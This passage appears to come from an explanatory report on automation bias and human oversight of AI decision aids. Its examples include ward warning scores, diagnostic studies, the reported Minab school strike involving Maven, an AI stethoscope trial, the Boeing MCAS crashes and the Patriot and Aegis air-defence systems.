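Flawed recommendations lowered diagnostic scores by 14 points in the earlier trial of 44 physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The nudges raised scores by about half that amount, though the comparison is inexact because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

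ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry of the same title describes how the traffic light worked. Three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if the average was 100%. The same physicians saw both the light and the benchmark figure, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The researchers had also planted the errors, which other models may detect more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

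A light that misses too many errors can do harm, because its green signals reassure people. Suppose the ward model produces 100 wrong scores and nurses accept 40 of them when there is no light. With a light, they check red scores carefully and accept only 10% of the wrong ones, but they relax about the others and accept 70% of the wrong ones. If the light turns red for a share s of the wrong scores, the number that nurses accept is

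100 × (0.1 × s + 0.7 × (1 − s))

If the light catches 70% of the model's errors, users accept 28 wrong scores, which is fewer than they accept with no light, but if it catches only 30%, they accept 52, which is more. With these figures, the light has to catch more than half of the model's errors to help, so a supplier should report the share it catches along with the model's accuracy.

### Explanations

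Explanations may not correct misplaced trust, although suppliers often offer them as the remedy. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, found that explanations in words often increase trust and the feeling of understanding without reliably improving judgement. Conversational explanations increased over-reliance, especially when fluent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that wrong suggestions misled people whether the AI gave only a label, its reasoning in text or highlighted passages.

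An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. A language model can write a fluent argument for a false conclusion, and readers may take the fluency as a sign of accuracy. An explanation also presents only some of the evidence. Suppose the ward system explains a score of 3% by citing a normal pulse and temperature. Both readings are correct, but the explanation leaves out the heart drug that keeps the man's pulse slow. A nurse who checks the explanation finds no error and may feel that the patient has been checked too. The explanation may also fail to describe how the model reached its score.

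The format makes a difference. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong advice followed |
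|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether only the diagnosis was wrong or the explanation was wrong too. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. This is awkward for designers because listing alternatives is normal medical practice and seems the more cautious choice.

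Spitzer and colleagues credit the success of step-by-step reasoning to physicians' ability to check it, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 showed its reasoning as when it gave a diagnosis with almost no explanation. They also received better advice in the step-by-step format, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way. The format kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. It had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this restriction also removed many of the cases where help could matter most.

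*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) takes a more hopeful view in its title. Explanations seem most likely to help when operators can check them against what they see. Samu and colleagues describe overlays on medical images that improved precision without adding to the workload, perhaps because users could compare the marked area with the image itself. On a ward, the equivalent is a line such as "breathing rate used: 16, entered by hand at 02:00". A nurse who can see the man gasping can then tell that the score is wrong without following the model's reasoning.

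### The age and source of the data

That line also shows where the figure came from and when. Correct data about the wrong aircraft may have misled the crew of the *Vincennes* twice, once through the transponder indicator and once, if Cox is right, through the reused track number. Neither display made the mismatch obvious. The inquiry recommended looking for a way to make the indicator follow the selected aircraft, which would have meant operators didn't have to remember the setting.

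On the ward, the interface must show each reading with the patient's name, the time of measurement and the source, such as the finger clip or a nurse's count. It must show the score with the age of the oldest reading used to calculate it. If the server ran the model at 02:00 on readings from 22:00, the label "updated 02:00" is true but misleading. A target list must likewise show the date of each building's last photograph, because the building may have changed hands since then.

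When a reading is so old that a score is unsafe to use, the software should remove the score from the screen, so that using old data takes a deliberate step. A small grey timestamp may not be enough warning, since the *Vincennes* officers had the correct altitude in front of them and did not look at it.

### Whether the system is working

Since a warning system is normally silent, its screen should show that it is running even when it has nothing to report. A line at the nurses' desk might read "24 of 26 patients scored, last update 01:58", with the names of the two unscored patients below it. This covers faults that the software can detect in itself, such as a lost connection, but not a model that keeps producing scores after they have become inaccurate.

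Operators may not notice that kind of failure either. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did so when asked directly.

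All the advice in the final stage was wrong, so the physicians, who were right 58% of the time, must have overruled the AI in at least 58% of cases. Yet most of them did not report that it had failed. A physician who repeatedly disagrees with the AI may attribute the disagreement to hard cases.

The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. In the last stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues, which may have lowered accuracy independently of the bad advice. Even with these limits, the result gives little reason to rely on individual nurses to detect a failing model. Neely reports that the researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. If the hospital finds that the model has become unreliable, the desk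 screen should display a warning to that effect and stop showing the scores.

### Advice before or after judgement

A common proposal for preventing automation bias is cognitive forcing, which means asking people to form their own view before they see the advice. The operator then has to look at the evidence at least once without the advice influencing them. In the heart-sound experiment, the group that worked this way did no better overall, and in the final stage its accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

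Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the experiment included only 48 physicians. Neely does not say whether the physicians who judged first started with wrong answers or gave up correct ones, and these problems would need different remedies. Still, the result is a reason not to treat cognitive forcing as a proven safeguard.

Good advice can also have less effect when it is delayed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions significantly improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Once people have settled on an explanation, they may read the advice mainly to confirm it.

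A ward could use both orders. A warning has to appear at once, because it is meant to send a nurse to a patient nobody is examining. On routine rounds, the phone could hide the score until the nurse has entered the readings and answered whether the patient looks worse. This would add only a few seconds, and it addresses a weak point in the ward's safety target, which assumes the rounds catch patients the software misses. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement, so the hospital would have to compare it with showing the score first.

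### The effort needed to disagree

BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. If approving takes one tap and rejecting requires a written reason, the interface biases the clinician towards approval before they have looked at the patient.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of such a difference. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type the correction let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), but accuracy did not differ in a model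 that allowed for participants' age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

So the extra effort mainly replaced one kind of error with the other. That matters on the ward, where accepting a false low score is far worse than doubting a correct one. The study's measure of accuracy counted both errors equally.

Making advice easier to reject also cannot help people who do not know it is wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

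Designers can require the most effort for actions where a mistake would do the most harm, whether or not the software recommends them. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a low risk score should be able to call the doctor with one tap and no explanation. Before a nurse dismisses a warning, the interface could require a new count of the patient's breaths, which takes a minute and provides evidence about whether the warning was right.

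Requiring a one-minute count before each dismissal would take more than an hour and a half of nursing time per 1,000 patients at the threshold that gave 98 false alarms. Samu and colleagues found that questions and feedback intended to make people reflect often reduced their performance because of the added mental effort. Nurses under pressure also find ways around such steps. A nurse who enters "16" without counting gives the model a false reading, which can lead it to give bad advice. The hospital should therefore ask for the count only when no recent one exists, and look for suspicious runs of identical entries.

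### From "clear" to something a hospital can test

A contract that says "the interface must be clear" gives a tester nothing to measure. A list of features is not much better, since the *Vincennes* consoles did have an altitude readout. A usable requirement states who must do what, how quickly and with how few errors. The figures below are examples for the ward, and a hospital would set its own:

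| User and situation | Task | Time limit | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night nurse with eight patients, who receives a warning while busy with one of them | Name the patient, the reading that has changed most and its age | 15 seconds | At most 5% of nurses get any of these wrong |
| A nurse at the desk at the start of a shift, when two of 26 patients have readings that are too old | Name every patient whom the system is not assessing | 20 seconds | At most 5% of nurses miss a patient or name a wrong one |
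| A nurse beside a training mannequin that breathes 26 times a minute, while the screen shows a score of 3% based on 16 breaths | Correct the reading and call the doctor | 3 minutes | At most 10% of nurses accept the score |

The last limit is that nurses may accept at most 10% of the wrong advice, a share that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* uses to measure over-reliance. The 10% comes from the ward's assumption that nurses on their rounds catch 9 in 10 of the patients the software misses. A nurse who called the doctor for every mannequin would pass this test, so some mannequins should breathe normally and have correct low scores, and there should be a separate limit on needless calls.

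By the 3/n rule, supporting a 5% limit requires testing 60 nurses with no failures, and a 10% limit requires 30. If one nurse fails, the 5% limit requires about 95. Each test must use a different nurse.

Passing the test does not show that the display and phone meet the ward's limit of losing at most 0.2% of warnings. Most nurses who misjudge the age of a reading will still go to the right bed, but when one goes to the wrong bed, the warning is lost. Supporting the 0.2% figure takes about 1,500 warnings without such an error, far more than a simulation with 60 nurses can provide, so the hospital has to keep counting these errors once the system is in use.

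## Connecting the system to data, other software and daily work

Integration is the connection of a system to its data sources, other software and the work routine. A simulation can show whether nurses understand a warning on their screen, but some warnings never reach the screen. The monitors, networks and databases between the patient and the nurse's phone come from several suppliers, and a fault in any of them can stop a correct warning or produce a wrong one. Testing a model on a tidy file of past records does not test its integration.

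### Availability in series

Suppose the ward's readings pass through five links before a nurse sees a warning: the unit that collects data from the bedside monitors, the hospital network, the electronic record, the server that runs the model, and the service that sends messages to phones. The warning arrives only if all five are working, so the availability of the chain is the product of the five:

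A = A₁ × A₂ × A₃ × A₄ × A₅

If each of the five links works 99.5% of the time, the whole chain works about 97.5% of the time (0.995⁵). The ward therefore goes without warnings for about 217 of the 8,760 hours in a year, although each supplier can truthfully report that its own product was down for only 44 hours.

The multiplication assumes that the links fail independently. If a single fault in the power supply caused every outage, all five links would go down together and the ward would lose 44 hours. If no two outages ever overlapped, it would lose 219 hours. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case for a chain, but an optimistic one for a backup such as the nurses' rounds.

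Every extra link adds downtime. If the hospital installs a sixth program to translate between an old record system and the new model, and that program is also available 99.5% of the time, yearly downtime rises from 217 hours to about 260. Adding a second message service that fails independently of the first only reduces the five-link chain's downtime to about 174 hours, because the other four links are as unreliable as before. To keep the whole chain's downtime below nine hours a year, each of the five links has to be available about 99.98% of the time, or down for less than two hours a year.

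The ward's safety target allows the warning system to miss 1 deterioration in 100 from all causes, or about one of the ward's 104. If outages fall evenly over the year, a chain that is down 2.5% of the time misses about 2.6 of them through outages alone. Links with 99.5% availability therefore cannot meet the target unless staff notice each outage and check patients by hand until it ends.

The length of the outages also matters. A loss of 217 hours could be 2,600 five-minute gaps, most of which would only delay a warning, or one nine-day outage. A contract should limit the longest outage as well as the yearly total. It should also specify whether planned maintenance counts, since technicians prefer to do it at night, when the fewest staff are on the ward.

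### Wrong data from a system that is running

The 217 hours exclude time when all five links are running but the data are wrong. Stale records, wrong units, unmapped fields and dropped messages all cause this, and each needs its own safeguard.

A record is stale when the world has changed since someone made it. The ward's server did this when it scored a patient at 02:00 on readings from 22:00. How old a record may be depends on how fast the thing it describes changes: an hour may be too long for a pulse, while a date of birth never expires. If a share c of records becomes wrong each year, the chance that a record is wrong after t years is

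1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

Suppose a military database lists buildings, and 1% of them change their use each year. After seven years without a check, about 68 in every 1,000 entries are wrong. To keep the figure below 1 in 1,000, someone would have to check every building about every five weeks. Few organisations could do that for a whole country, but they can check the entries they are about to use.

As with the ward's "updated 02:00" label, the relevant time is when the measurement was taken. If a program copies the whole database every night and gives each entry a new timestamp, a ten-year-old record looks a few hours old.

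Wrong units are most dangerous when the wrong number still looks reasonable. Lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe infection, is one example. Some laboratories report it in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about nine times as large. Suppose a model is built for milligrams per decilitre and the laboratory switches to millimoles per litre. For a patient with a dangerous lactate of 5 millimoles per litre, the model should receive 45. It receives 5 instead, which is normal in milligrams per decilitre, and lowers the patient's score. A check that rejects only impossible values would not catch this error.

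A field is unmapped when one program sends an item that the other has no place for. Suppose the hospital buys a new type of oxygen mask, and the record lists it under a code that the model's supplier has never seen. The server discards the code and treats the patient as breathing ordinary air. The model then gives a blood oxygen level of 96% the same score as it would for someone breathing without help, although that level is much less reassuring in a patient on a high flow of oxygen. Blank fields can be just as misleading, because many models fill them with a typical value, which is usually a healthy one.

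Messages can be lost when the sender transmits them once without checking that they arrived. If the server takes a minute to restart, the readings from that minute may be lost. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order, and an old reading may then overwrite a newer one.

A hospital can turn each of these faults into a requirement and test it by causing the fault on purpose, on a copy of the system that has no real patients in it. The limits here are examples:

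| Fault | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | The server removes any score that rests on a pulse more than an hour old and shows "no score: pulse too old" | Disconnect the monitors for 61 minutes |
| Wrong unit | Every laboratory result carries its unit, and the server rejects a result without one | Send 5 millimoles, 45 milligrams and a bare 5; the first two must give the same score and the third must give an error |
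| Unmapped field | The server reports every unknown code to the technical staff and shows the nurse which information is missing | Enter an oxygen device that does not exist |
| Dropped message | The server numbers its messages so that a gap is visible, and it sends a warning to a second nurse if the first nurse's phone does not confirm receipt within two minutes | Switch off the phone and trigger a warning |

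Someone has to repeat these tests whenever the hospital or any of the suppliers changes its software, because an update to the laboratory's program can break a connection that the model's supplier did not change. Between updates, daily counts of patient data entries help detect faults. If 30% of patients usually have an entry for oxygen treatment and the figure drops to 2% overnight, the most likely explanation is a broken connection.

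These checks miss a wrong value that is recent, complete and plausible, such as a recorded rate of 16 breaths a minute for a man who is taking 26. They can also add to alarm fatigue if half the patients on a screen are marked "data too old".

### The strike on a school in Minab

Outdated data appear to have contributed to one of the deadliest American military errors in decades. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

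Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites the most carefully documented count, by Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156. Iranian officials said at least 175, and state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

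The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was a target of the strikes. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the two. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military.

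At least one American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. An official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

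The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder adds that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any database was down. In terms of the ward example, a message went missing and left a stale record in place, and an availability figure would have shown neither problem.

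### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

Senior US commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

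*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese state news agency report that also draws on CNN, describes how the backlog arose. Senior Pentagon officials were pressing junior officers for targets. With little time, analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat. When the war began, they had still not updated many records of lower-priority sites, and some of these records were about ten years old.

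Both MIDB and MARS reportedly carried a warning that information on Iranian targets needed an update before use. If that warning covered most of the Iranian records, users could not have learned from it that the entry for Minab was worse than the rest. The warning concerned the age of the record. The fact that the building was a school, which would have stopped the strike, was in the unconnected tool. Even so, an update was the right thing to require, since checking a recent image would probably have been enough. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

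A stricter requirement would have turned the warning into a block. The software would keep a fixed site off the strike list until someone had compared the record with a recent image. A commander could override the block only one target at a time, by name and with a reason. If one check takes an analyst an hour, 1,000 sites would take 100 analysts ten hours, which is a heavy burden on the eve of a war. But a naval base, unlike a missile launcher, stays where it is, so analysts could lighten that burden by spreading most of the work over the preceding years.

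The military keeps a separate list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, which might have revealed the error. But that list was also out of date, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He told the Associated Press that updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office. A second data source can help catch errors in the first only if someone keeps it up to date.

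### What part Maven played

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, as a data-fusion and decision-support program. The system combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests possible targets and helps staff choose weapons. It also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Sources differ on how much Claude contributed. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

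Early accounts of the strike blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that the error was a common human one in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who agreed. They said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab would have been on a list analysts had built over decades.

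Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible only if someone has connected the software to current images and set it to check them. Reviewers who notice something odd about a target commonly ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. Nobody has established whether they asked for one at Minab, and people with outdated information had little reason to.

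In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation that gave AI a larger role in the Minab school strike. Chennamkulath (2026), summarising it in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry described a chain of failures that included old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, relays that Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the record for Minab.

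Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Despite conflicting headlines, these accounts all place the original error in the intelligence record, and none reports that Maven turned a school into a military target. It is still disputed whether Maven made it less likely that a person would catch the error. It could have done so by speeding up the work until nobody had time to check, or by giving staff the impression that the software had already checked. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, suggests that Maven may have lent old target codes "a false aura of analytical confidence" if it took them in without verifying them.

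The evidence for the speed is stronger than the evidence for the false reassurance. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people were reviewing targets at the same time and had started before the war. The report about staff expectations comes from unnamed officials and does not establish how many people held the belief or whether any of them handled the Minab record. If staff relied on Maven in this way, they made an omission error, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator who missed problems when their automated aid did not alert them.

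The mismatch between what some staff expected and what Palantir says it promised is an integration fault, whoever is legally responsible. The agency supplied the data and Central Command was supposed to check them, but some of its staff thought the software did so. Similar misunderstandings can occur without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based on old maps. According to the New York Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. For every connection between two systems or organisations, a written requirement therefore has to name who checks the data, what they check for, and what the receiver may assume.

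The buyer has to ask for such checks. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that prevent such harm, so they do not get them. He also warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Erfan. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence. The new functions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they do not prove that the old version was defective, since companies often add safeguards after an accident.

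Automatic checks of this kind will also raise false alarms. Targeting experts have suggested comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are civilian buildings, and the comparison flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It then produces 4 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Analysts would need about 52 hours to review them all at half an hour each. That time is worth spending to identify four schools or clinics, but the comparison misses the fifth, and a hurried reviewer may take the lack of a flag as clearance.

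The military's findings could settle some of these questions. Cohen reports that an investigator from outside Central Command submitted them in April 2026, and that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them. The accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on Maven therefore rest largely on unnamed sources.

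### AI stethoscopes in British general practice

A system with sound data can still change little if it does not fit into the working day. The TRICORDER trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, tested AI stethoscopes in 205 UK general practices. The software analyses a recording of the heart for signs of disease, including heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Early treatment helps, but the first symptoms, such as breathlessness and tiredness, have many other causes, and doctors often miss the condition.

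The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive the stethoscopes or carry on as usual. Practices with the stethoscopes detected no more heart failure overall than the others. But heart failure was detected more often in patients examined with the device than in comparable patients elsewhere. After a year, about 70% of the equipped practices were using it rarely or not at all.

The comparison of examined patients is too weak to show that the stethoscope works and that the only problem was doctors not using it, because doctors chose whom to examine. They were probably more likely to use the device when a patient was breathless or had swollen ankles, and such patients are more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses.

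Suppose doctors use a useless AI on 200 patients, most of them breathless, and 10 turn out to have heart failure. Researchers compare them with 200 patients of the same age and sex from other practices, few of whom are breathless, and 4 of those have heart failure. The detection rate is two and a half times as high in the first group, although the AI found nobody the doctors would have missed. Researchers can reduce this bias by matching patients on everything in their records, but doctors often don't record a hunch that something is wrong with the heart.

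The randomized comparison avoids the problem. The researchers chose at random which practices received the stethoscope, so the two groups should have been similar on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. They then compared whole practices, whether or not a doctor had used the stethoscope on a particular patient.

The same feature makes it hard for a randomized trial to detect a benefit when few people use the device. Suppose a group of practices would normally find 100 cases of heart failure a year, and doctors use the stethoscope on patients who account for 10 of them. If it raises detection among those patients by half, from 10 cases to 15, the total rises from 100 to 105. Practices differ by more than that, so a trial could easily miss the improvement. TRICORDER therefore doesn't establish how much the stethoscope could achieve with regular use, but it does show whether handing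 out the device raises detection under present conditions, which a health service would want to know before buying thousands.

Poor links to the practices' electronic health records contributed to the low use. When a device does not file its own results, the doctor has to copy them into the record and request any follow-up test separately. If that takes three minutes of a ten-minute appointment, it leaves less time for whatever else the patient came for. If nobody copies a result, the next doctor who sees the patient will not find it in the record. The trial did not compare well-connected stethoscopes with poorly connected ones, so it did not measure how much use would have increased with better links. Lack of time, staff turnover or doubts about the results might have reduced use even with better links.

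A buyer can still write requirements for daily use into the contract. For an AI stethoscope, the contract might require that the result appear in the right patient's record within a minute without any typing, and that the doctor can request the follow-up blood test from the same screen. It might also require that the examination add no more than one minute to an appointment. The practice should also agree in advance which patients to examine, for example everyone over 60 who reports breathlessness, and check each month how many of them the doctors examined. If the share falls from 80% to 40% in the second month, the practice can ask the doctors why and fix a slow login or a missing link while most of them still use the device.

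## Taking over when the system is wrong or down

Even a well-connected system will sometimes stop or give wrong advice, and its operators must then do the work themselves. A plan with only the line "staff will revert to manual checks" leaves out how long the switch takes and whether staff can still do those checks well.

### Takeover as a time budget

An operator who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. Takeover time is the sum of these steps, and it has to fit into the time available:

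notice + diagnose + decide + act ≤ time available

The time available runs from the failure to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm.

Suppose the ward's server stops at 02:00, just as a patient begins to deteriorate. The hospital's doctors want a nurse to reach such a patient within 60 minutes. Three nurses look after 26 patients, and the busiest has nine. The deteriorating patient may be the last of the nine that nurse checks.

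| Step | No alarm when scores stop | Alarm when scores stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the desk screen is out of date | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| Find out whether the phones or the server failed | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Decide to switch to checks by hand | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Check nine patients at four minutes each | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Total | 111 minutes | 52 minutes |

Nurses can take over in time if an alarm sounds, but without one they need almost twice the time available. Even if they diagnosed the fault and decided what to do instantly, taking over without an alarm would still need 96 minutes, which is too long.

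The table uses slow times because if a hospital plans with averages and the average takeover barely meets the limit, roughly half of all takeovers will come too late.

An alarm does not help when a model keeps running but its scores have become wrong. Nurses may not notice the errors, just as most physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not, and a takeover plan cannot meet a 60-minute limit if nobody knows to start it. Patients need a safeguard that is already running, such as the nurses' rounds.

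### The four seconds Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS, a program meant to prevent stalls, had wrongly pushed the nose down. According to a congressional report described by CBS News, Boeing had assumed that a pilot could respond to such a fault in about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded this, but Boeing never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator.

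Boeing's figure comes from federal guidelines, which assume a response within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The article adds that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed. That makes diagnosis very slow, because pilots won't suspect a program they have never heard of. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House inquiry, wrote that Boeing removed a cockpit alert for MCAS that had been part of an early design.

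The NTSB, the US accident investigator, pointed out that the crews also faced several alarms at once. It recommended that manufacturers test how pilots respond to all the alerts a failure could set off. Boeing had not done this, according to Aerospace America. The same applies on a hospital ward, where a nurse who has practised with only a single error message will be slower when the server fails while two phones are ringing and a patient's drip is beeping.

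### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often badly prepared to take over. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the hardest cases, to the operator. The operator also loses the practice that routine work used to provide. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise the result in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: the more a system can do, the less ready its operator is to step in when it matters most.

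Before the ward had software, its nurses found about 94 of the 104 deteriorations a year on their rounds, or nearly five each if 20 nurses shared the work. Software that flags 85% of these patients first leaves about 16 a year for the nurses to find unaided, less than one each. Those 16 are also the patients the model missed, such as a man whose heart drug keeps his pulse slow.

Making a system more reliable also gives staff less practice at working without it, so they are less prepared for each outage. With the chain of five links that is down 2.5% of the time, a nurse who works 1,700 hours a year spends about 42 of them without warnings. If the suppliers cut the downtime to 0.1%, that falls to less than two hours.

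People who have been supervising a process respond more slowly and less accurately when they have to take over than people who have been running it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It happens partly because supervisors lose track of the current situation. A nurse who took the 23:00 and midnight readings by hand already knows which patients look worse, while a nurse who was waiting for warnings has to find out. A good on-screen summary can restore much of that awareness within minutes. Supervisors can also lose skill, which is harder to restore because it fades over months and returns only with practice.

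Air France Flight 447 was lost over the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot handed over at about the worst moment, when the pilots could not trust their speed readings either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that ice caused the speed readings to disagree and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and failed to recognise it, although the computer was warning of one. Many other alerts made the situation hard to understand. Critics also asked whether the aircraft's protections had weakened its pilots' flying skills, but a single accident cannot show how much each cause contributed.

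### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's rules and training can also leave operators unready to step in. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are both air-defence systems with similar automatic functions. Crews can identify radar tracks by hand or let the software do it. They can also let either system fire by itself unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services use these functions:

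| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favours decisions by the crew |
| Training | Reviewers criticised "rote drills" that gave little practice in judgement | A 1991 manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty |
| Staffing and habits | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a track |
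| Fatal error | Two allied aircraft in 2003, three dead | An Iranian airliner in 1988, some 290 dead |

Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005. It found a chain of human and technical failures, and judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software unsuited to the mission.

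In some of the incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode and fired only after a person approved the shot. The crews had the authority to refuse but lacked the training to recognise when they should. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given them a reason not to look for errors.

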